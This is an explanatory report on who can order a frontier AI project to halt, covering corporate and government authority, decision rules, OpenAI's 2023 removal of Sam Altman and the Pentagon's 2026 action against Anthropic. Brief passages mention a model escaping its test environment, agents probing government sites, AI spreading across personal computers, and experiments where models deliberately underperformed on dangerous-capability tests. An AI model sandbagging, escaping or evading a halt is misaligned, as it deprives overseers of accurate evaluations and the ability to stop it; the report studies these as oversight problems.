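# Who can order a frontier AI project to stop: executive authority in governments and companies

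## What has to be decided, and by whom

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A few companies build them, the best known being OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind. Parts of this work stopped at short notice several times in 2026. An export-control order from the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and OpenAI halted training twice in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. These were drastic actions, meaning steps that halt, recall, restrict, take over or damage a frontier project at high cost and on short notice. Authorisation is the approval of such an action by a person or body with the right to decide, before others carry it out.

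If a project looked dangerous tonight, say because a model under test had broken out of its test environment, the company could stop it, provided the people who noticed could reach someone with the authority and the passwords. It is much less clear who outside the company could. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, company policies among them, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. No American instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. A bill in Congress would create that power, but it was still in committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). To act tonight, American officials would have to use a power that Congress created for something else.

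### The kinds of drastic action

Halting training is the mildest step. Developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the latest one, so they lose mostly time and money. Stopping internal use is a separate decision and easy to forget. A company can halt the training of a new model while its staff and automated agents keep using the version that already exists, which outsiders may not know about. Both orders normally come from inside the company.

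Recalling a released model means withdrawing it from customers. A company can do that within hours if the model runs on the company's own computers, but not after it has published the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model), because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. In the European Union, the Commission also has the power to recall a model.

Restricting access leaves the model running but cuts off certain users or abilities, and the US government has a tool for this. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. Such a letter can reach a company's own foreign staff because of the deemed export rule, under which a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign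 engineer in California has legally exported it to the engineer's home country. In practice a restriction can easily turn into a recall, as when an order about foreigners cut off all of Anthropic's users because the company could not reliably sort them by nationality.

The decision to take control of a company or its weights belongs to a government, or to whoever appoints the company's directors. A US president would probably need a statute that authorizes the takeover. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The president also decides whether to secretly sabotage a foreign project, and approves covert operations abroad in a written finding. A company that hacked a foreign rival on its own initiative would be committing a crime.

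State governors are a less obvious source of authority to stop a project. Many state emergency statutes cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, and a declaration often allows the governor to suspend regulatory statutes and commandeer private property. Legislators wrote those statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, so it is unclear how far a governor could apply them to a data centre.

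### From warning to reversal

The steps are much the same for any action, though in a hurry some happen late or not at all. Someone raises a warning and someone assesses it. A person with authority decides, and others carry out the decision. The decider then notifies whatever board, court or legislature oversees the decision. Finally, the decision is reviewed and, if the danger has passed or never existed, reversed.

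Aviation regulators have the most practice at ordering a stop. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, Europe's on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA issued its own emergency order on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez points out that AI governance has no counterpart to this process of repair and conditional return.

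Recognizing danger is also harder with AI. A plane crash is public, whereas the first sign of a dangerous model is likely to be a log entry or a test result inside the company. People can also misjudge a danger when the alarms work. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed several alarms to a familiar fault, and four workers died in the gas release.

Whoever gives the order, the company almost always has to carry it out, because its engineers run the machines. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. A halt at one of them can leave work running at another. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a system in known data centres is fairly straightforward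 to shut down, but one that has spread across personal computers would be much harder to stop and might be impossible even to find.

American agencies that can order an activity to stop typically do so first and face a court afterwards, and the court's ruling does not always settle the matter. When the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a district court blocked the ban as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department replaced it with another to the same effect, and an appeals court refused to treat this as contempt. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A right to court review may therefore do little to protect people if the order harms them before the judge rules.

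California officials have proposed the same approach for AI, in which the state gives the order first and review follows. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises their November 2026 plan. The state could halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, but it would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, and a state office would have to investigate every case afterwards. The plan needs the legislature's approval, and California has no such power today.

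### Who holds the authority

In an ordinary company, the chief executive runs the business, which includes deciding what to train and what to switch off. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss that person, and can reserve particular decisions for itself. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, but they cannot order staff to shut down a model. A chief executive can therefore act in minutes, a board in hours or days if enough directors can be reached, and shareholders in weeks at best. The board also gets much of its information about the company from the chief executive it is supposed to supervise.

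AI companies have altered this pattern. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the commercial company and can replace them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The board committee that reviews safety also belongs to the nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published by critics of the company's 2025 reorganisation, the nonprofit can halt a model's release, and the commercial company's directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. By September 2026 the same critics sounded less sure, writing that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

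In the US government, Congress usually gives a power by statute to a named cabinet secretary or agency. The president can direct these officials and dismiss most of them, but one of them normally has to sign the order and defend it in court. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls under a 2018 act. Perez describes how widely agencies differ in what they may do alone. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first persuade a federal court. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order against dangerous air pollution, for up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. The FAA can ground an entire fleet without anyone else's approval.

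Congress has not placed frontier AI anywhere on that range. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that nobody knows which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, and that no thresholds define a breach. The executive can still impose heavy sanctions without publishing its reasons. Cato is a libertarian think tank and generally suspicious of regulators, but its objection is just as relevant to people who want more government intervention, since an official with no clear mandate may also hesitate when the danger is real.

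### Two errors, and how many people should have to agree

Anyone with the authority to stop a project can raise a false alarm, by taking drastic action when there is no emergency, or miss a real emergency by failing to act. Making the order easier to give reduces missed emergencies but adds false alarms.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out what happens when several people can each act alone. Suppose that *N* people all want the common good, and that each will act if his or her own estimate of the action's value comes out positive. The estimates contain random, independent errors. If the action is in truth harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, then the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

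1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which climbs towards certainty as *N* grows. Take an action whose true value lies one standard deviation of error below zero. One person alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, and a group of four about half the time. Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody leans towards action. The most extreme estimate decides, which for a shutdown means that the most alarmed official decides for everyone. The same thing happens in reverse when any one member can block a step, as with the veto in the UN Security Council: then the least alarmed decides.

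In a hypothetical group of five officials who judge independently, each wrongly sees an emergency 10% of the time when there is none, and recognises a real one 80% of the time.

| Who must agree | False alarms | Real emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 99.97% |
| Three of the five | 0.86% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

The majority rule is often the best choice, but that depends on how rare emergencies are and how much worse it is to miss one than to act on a false alarm. Suppose one warning in a hundred is real. If any official may act, only about 2% of the shutdowns will be justified, against a little over half under the majority rule. Letting any one official act is still better if a missed emergency does more than about 690 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio isn't absurd when a false alarm means a temporary loss of service and a missed emergency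 means a catastrophe. But if the action is seizing a company or attacking another country's data centre, a false alarm would do enormous harm, and the case for letting one official act alone mostly disappears.

This is a reason to use different rules for different steps. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any worried staff member should be able to trigger an initial halt, that longer pauses should need increasingly senior approval, and that the technical teams should present a safety case to the board before training resumes. OpenAI has a similar rule in place. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This will cause some needless pauses, but each one is short and covers a single activity.

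Some papers object to the curse itself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common idea that it afflicts all agents. Bostrom and colleagues show that people who allow for the chance that they are the outlier can largely escape it, by demanding stronger evidence the more others could act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, building on the original paper's concession that much historical progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may be easier to remember. Their own hard case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. His case is a good argument for letting a lone employee raise the alarm, but a weaker one for letting a lone cabinet secretary order a stop, because the force of the state would be behind a secretary's mistake.

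Secrecy undermines the majority rule in particular. The 0.86% in the table depends on the five officials making their mistakes independently, and Bostrom and colleagues likewise say that voting corrects for bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. When a matter is secret, few people may see the evidence, and they often get it from one briefing by one agency or company. Suppose that in half of all cases the five believe the briefing, which is as fallible as any one of them. False alarms under the majority rule then rise from 0.86% to 5.4%, and the share of real emergencies caught falls from 94% to 87%. If they always believe the briefing, the figures are 10% and 80% under any voting rule, the same as for one official deciding alone.

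The model under suspicion can also lead everyone judging it to make the same mistake. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities, and a result like that would mislead everyone who read the same report. Adding more readers would hardly help, but a second team running its own tests would help if there were time and the company gave it access.

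## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. This is the best-documented case of a board dismissing the chief executive of a frontier AI company, because a law firm reviewed the decision and several people involved have since described it under oath. The directors were not trying to halt any AI work. But dismissal is a board's last resort if it wants to halt something and the chief executive refuses, so its power to stop a project depends partly on whether it can make a dismissal last.

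### A board with a duty to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial company to raise capital and capped what investors could earn. OpenAI said at the time that the company's primary fiduciary duty, meaning its legal duty of loyalty, was to the nonprofit's charter, and that the nonprofit's board would control the company. Investors signed agreements accepting this. The directors owed investors no comparable duty, and the independent directors held no equity.

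By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the board's chairman and the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were executives. Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) came from outside the company. The bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. As the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out, four people could therefore dismiss the head of a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and if they had stayed, a majority would have required five votes.

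Investors had no say in the board's vote to remove Altman, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. They included Microsoft, which invested $13 billion over five years.

### The memo

Sutskever told a court in May 2026 that he had thought for at least a year about removing Altman and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In 2023 he took his concerns to the outside directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He criticised Brockman in a second memo.

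In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that he sent the main memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also the only source for a passage on why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. She had heard the story from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked about it. Another passage accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, had said about the deployment safety board, the internal panel that reviews models before release. Sutskever did not ask Kwon either. When a lawyer asked Sutskever whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo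 through that panel, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

Much of the evidence behind the four directors' votes had passed through one executive and then one director, so the votes were less independent than they could appear. The directors' position was close to that of officials who all believe the same briefing. The outside directors also had some grounds of their own. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman told the board three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the safety panel when only one had. She also said smaller interactions over the years had made her doubt him.

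The directors had another reason to act quickly, or at least secretly. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have needed only one more vote to remove her. If they had then filled her seat with an ally of Altman's, his opponents could have had at most three of the six votes.

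### Five days

The board voted at about noon in California on 17 November. Altman learned of his removal on a video call, minutes before it took effect. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, who lost the chairmanship the same day, had not known about the meeting. Microsoft had little notice, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had not known about the dismissal beforehand.

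OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. It gave no other reason and no example. OpenAI named Murati interim chief executive and predicted a seamless transition. Fortune (2023) reported that staff heard the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with safety or security practices.

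Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. By the next day Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up a new company to take in OpenAI's staff, according to court documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Altman meanwhile worked on his return with lawyers, a communications adviser and Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky. The board considered reinstating him but decided against it. It also held unsuccessful talks with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever attributed the idea to Toner, who publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

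By then, Murati was working to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday, 745 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. He said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Microsoft announced the same day that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a research team.

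The board gave way on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman's return became official the next day. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* sets out the terms in messages to staff from Altman and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Taylor became chairman, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other directors. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and the new board promised an independent review. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

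### What the review and the trial added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

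OpenAI never released the full report, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. These are reasons for caution about the judgement that his conduct did not require dismissal. The criticisms of the process are better supported, because Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, made similar ones, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience.

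More evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and asked the court, among other things, to remove both men from their posts. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. It did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and so did not settle whether Altman misled his board. The nine jurors were unanimous but only advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* reported that the case was then headed for appeal.

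The testimony is fairly consistent about the reasons for the removal. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, covering Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also testified that he had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel (Futurism). Altman denied the central charge, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" but "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

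All of these witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever, for example, held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the decision. Still, Murati's testimony gives first-hand support for part of the memo, and only a small circle of people could have known in November 2023 that such support existed.

WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the motive is compatible with complaints about skipped safety reviews if the directors objected to being misinformed about whether anyone had checked, rather than worrying that a particular model was dangerous. McCauley said that the nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed (Piedmont Exedra). A board that relies on executives for information cannot easily tell when it should stop something.

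### Was the secrecy necessary?

Sutskever thought that Altman could have blocked his removal if he had heard of the plan, and the vote count supports this view. The plan needed four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman would not have voted for it, so Altman needed to win over only one of the other four directors. One of those four, Sutskever, changed sides within three days under pressure from staff and colleagues. Altman could have begun to organise that pressure earlier, and with a week's notice he might well have prevented the vote.

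The directors had kept their plan secret enough to win the vote, but they had told so few people that no one outside the board was ready to defend the decision. Nadella said that as the largest investor he should have had a call beforehand, and that he could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards. He described those days as "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). The directors had also not found a chief executive who would stand by the dismissal. Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, then helped to bring him back. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff.

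The need to keep Altman from finding out explains only part of this. Once he knew, the directors could have published examples, or at least shown some to Shear and Nadella. They may have held back to protect their sources, since the screenshots would have pointed to Murati. Before the vote, they could have asked an outside lawyer to check the memo with the people it mentioned, and they could have approached a possible permanent successor.

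Every extra confidant would have added some risk of a leak. The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If each person has an independent 5% chance of letting the secret out, a plan known to five people leaks 23% of the time and one known to ten people leaks 40% of the time. The added risk was probably still worth taking. A leak would have left Altman in charge, but he ended up in charge after the vote anyway, and three directors lost their seats.

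It is less certain that the board would have won if it had prepared better. Employees had money at stake as well as loyalty, because the dismissal endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The accusations against Altman are now public, some of them made under oath, yet he kept his job through the trial. Evidence may count for more in the first hours of a crisis than years later, when people have accepted the outcome, but that is not enough reason to assume that a longer press release would have saved the board's plan.

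### Would an order to stop have held?

Nothing the directors did in dismissing Altman fits an order to stop. No one told the engineers to pause a training run or withdraw a model. The directors gave the job to Murati, who already led research, product and safety, and Shear was interested in commercialising the technology with the board's support. Some observers at the time nevertheless took the dismissal for an attempt to slow AI down. The Economist suggested that the directors might have objected to Altman's pursuit of new products without enough concern for safety.

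The episode tested how far a board's legal power reaches. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that they had used it properly. But to make the dismissal last, they needed engineers to keep working, a partner to keep supplying computing power, and investors to keep funding the company. None of these groups had a vote, but all could withdraw their support. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, and described the arrangement as giving Microsoft control without any formal rule granting it. Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff also made threatening to resign less risky for the people who signed the letter.

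A board that ordered a halt would depend on the same employees and ask more of them. Replacing the chief executive left almost everyone's work unchanged, but a long halt would stop their work and take away much of the value of their shares. If they then moved to a company with the computers to continue, the research would carry on outside the nonprofit's control.

The directors faced this problem when they met with the executive team after the dismissal. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her logic is sound for a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity, and a board needs at least one director willing to say it, because a threat to wreck the company works only on people who want it to survive. Sutskever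 testified that he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that the situation was nowhere near that extreme. OpenAI's collapse also probably would not have slowed AI development for long, because Microsoft was ready to hire the staff.

A halt has some advantages over a dismissal. It can be short and cover a single model. The directors can justify it with a test result or a log that engineers can inspect, whereas the board that accused Altman of dishonesty was asking employees to take its word over that of someone they knew. The chief executive may also agree with the order, which would avoid most of the difficulties of 2023. A board that acts against its chief executive on evidence it will not show should expect its order to last only days. That might be enough to contain an immediate danger, provided the engineers obeyed in the meantime, but not to make a lasting change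 of course.

OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports this from trial documents analysed by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. The nonprofit could avoid the two-thirds requirement by replacing the commercial company's directors. But at the time of the trial the two boards had the same members except for the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee, so a group too small to dismiss Altman directly might also struggle to replace the directors. The higher threshold protects a chief executive against a hasty vote like the one in 2023, but it also lets a minority of directors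 keep in office a chief executive who refuses to carry out a stop.

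## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic, early 2026

A cabinet secretary can't dismiss an AI company's chief executive, as OpenAI's directors could, but he can stop his own department from using the company's products and may try to stop others. Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), did both to Anthropic after it refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with its Claude models. Anthropic went on training and selling Claude, so the orders restricted the company without halting its work. It estimated that the full set of orders would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

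### Two limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, or alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it.

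In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, and argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

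According to WFMD radio, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide on them. Michael later testified in writing that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The department saw this as a veto over military operations, while Amodei presented the limits as a judgement about what the models could safely do.

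### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

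At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The military and some other agencies were given six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that the decision was final and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

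Agencies obeyed at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the orders meant for them. No official had yet written the assessment the law required.

### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, would have worked in the opposite direction. It lets the president, or an official he delegates the power to, require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. In 2023 Joe Biden used another part of the act to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked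 that order in 2025.

It is less clear that the act could have removed Anthropic's two limits. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the supplier does not make the product. Hegseth could have replied that he wanted the same Claude with fewer conditions. That argument is easier to make about removing a limit from a contract than about retraining a model to stop refusing certain tasks, which is closer to ordering a new product. Hegseth never used the act, so no court had to decide the question.

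A president might use the same power against a company that wanted to stop. If Anthropic withdrew a model it considered dangerous while the military still depended on it, a priority order could require the company to keep supplying it.

Lin considered the threat inconsistent with the designation, since the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it. This is a fair reason to doubt Hegseth's sincerity, but it is not conclusive, because a department that depends heavily on a supplier it distrusts could believe that the supplier is both essential and dangerous.

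### What the supply-chain statutes require

On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations, each under a separate statute. Congress drafted the older provision, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it worried that a global electronics industry had made military systems vulnerable to attack. The department's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer provision, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too.

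| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Who signs | The secretary, after consulting procurement officials | The head of the agency, after a joint recommendation from its acquisition and information chiefs |
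| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Company's right to reply | None before the decision | 30 days before the decision, except in urgent cases |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of the milder measures considered | The same |

The exception for urgent cases let Hegseth act before hearing from Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he determined that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The department then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. That delay makes it hard to see why Anthropic could not have had a week to respond, though it does not prove that the urgency was false, because removing software that units rely on can also do harm.

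Neither statute authorizes a ban as broad as the one in Hegseth's post. His lawyers conceded in court that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, and they did not try to defend that part of the order. He had still not withdrawn it by late August.

### The negotiator's memo

The whole official case for treating Anthropic as a risk under section 3252 was a four-page memo by Michael, dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, who had not been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the rules.

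Michael argued that a "potentially manageable" business matter had become an unacceptable threat. He gave four reasons: Anthropic insisted on its terms, it supposedly demanded a role in approving operations, it acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. On the last point, both sides accept that Amodei had already told the department the company had no objection. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

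Two Anthropic executives said in sworn statements that the company could not do this, and the government never rebutted them. The department tests each new model and decides when to install it. Michael repeated the claim to the court on 17 March but had dropped it by 24 March. The government's lawyers then said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the danger was a future version that Anthropic might secretly have altered. Michael could have corrected the mistake beforehand by asking his own department's model testers or by showing Anthropic the memo, which the company first saw after suing. The government later filed the entire record publicly, so secrecy was no reason to withhold the memo.

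The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer jointly recommended the designation, but they relied on Michael's analysis, so their agreement was weak evidence that he was right. Congress was no better placed to judge the decision, because the six identical letters Hegseth sent to its committees didn't discuss the milder measures he was supposed to have considered.

On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

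### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One was the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The other was Lin's court in San Francisco, where Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media posts. It argued there that the government had punished it for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no hearing. It also argued that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute and the president had exceeded his powers.

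The government based its argument on the military's freedom to choose its suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyers said that Anthropic had made itself untrustworthy by trying to restrict the military's use of its models, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). They later said that ending Anthropic's own contracts would not be enough, because Claude would still reach the department through other companies' products.

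Anthropic did not dispute that the department could drop it as a supplier and had offered to help with the change. It objected to the label and the bans that went beyond replacing a supplier. Lin mostly agreed, finding in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of 26 March that the orders were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She suspended them but left the department free to switch suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

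The D.C. Circuit was more reluctant to intervene, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in two courts when the export-control order took two of its models offline in June.

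Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, six months after the posts. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, denied it a hearing and misapplied section 3252, which covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that she made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a short stay.

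On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on section 4713, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised, the Associated Press reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority considered training a model to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, consistent with the words around it.

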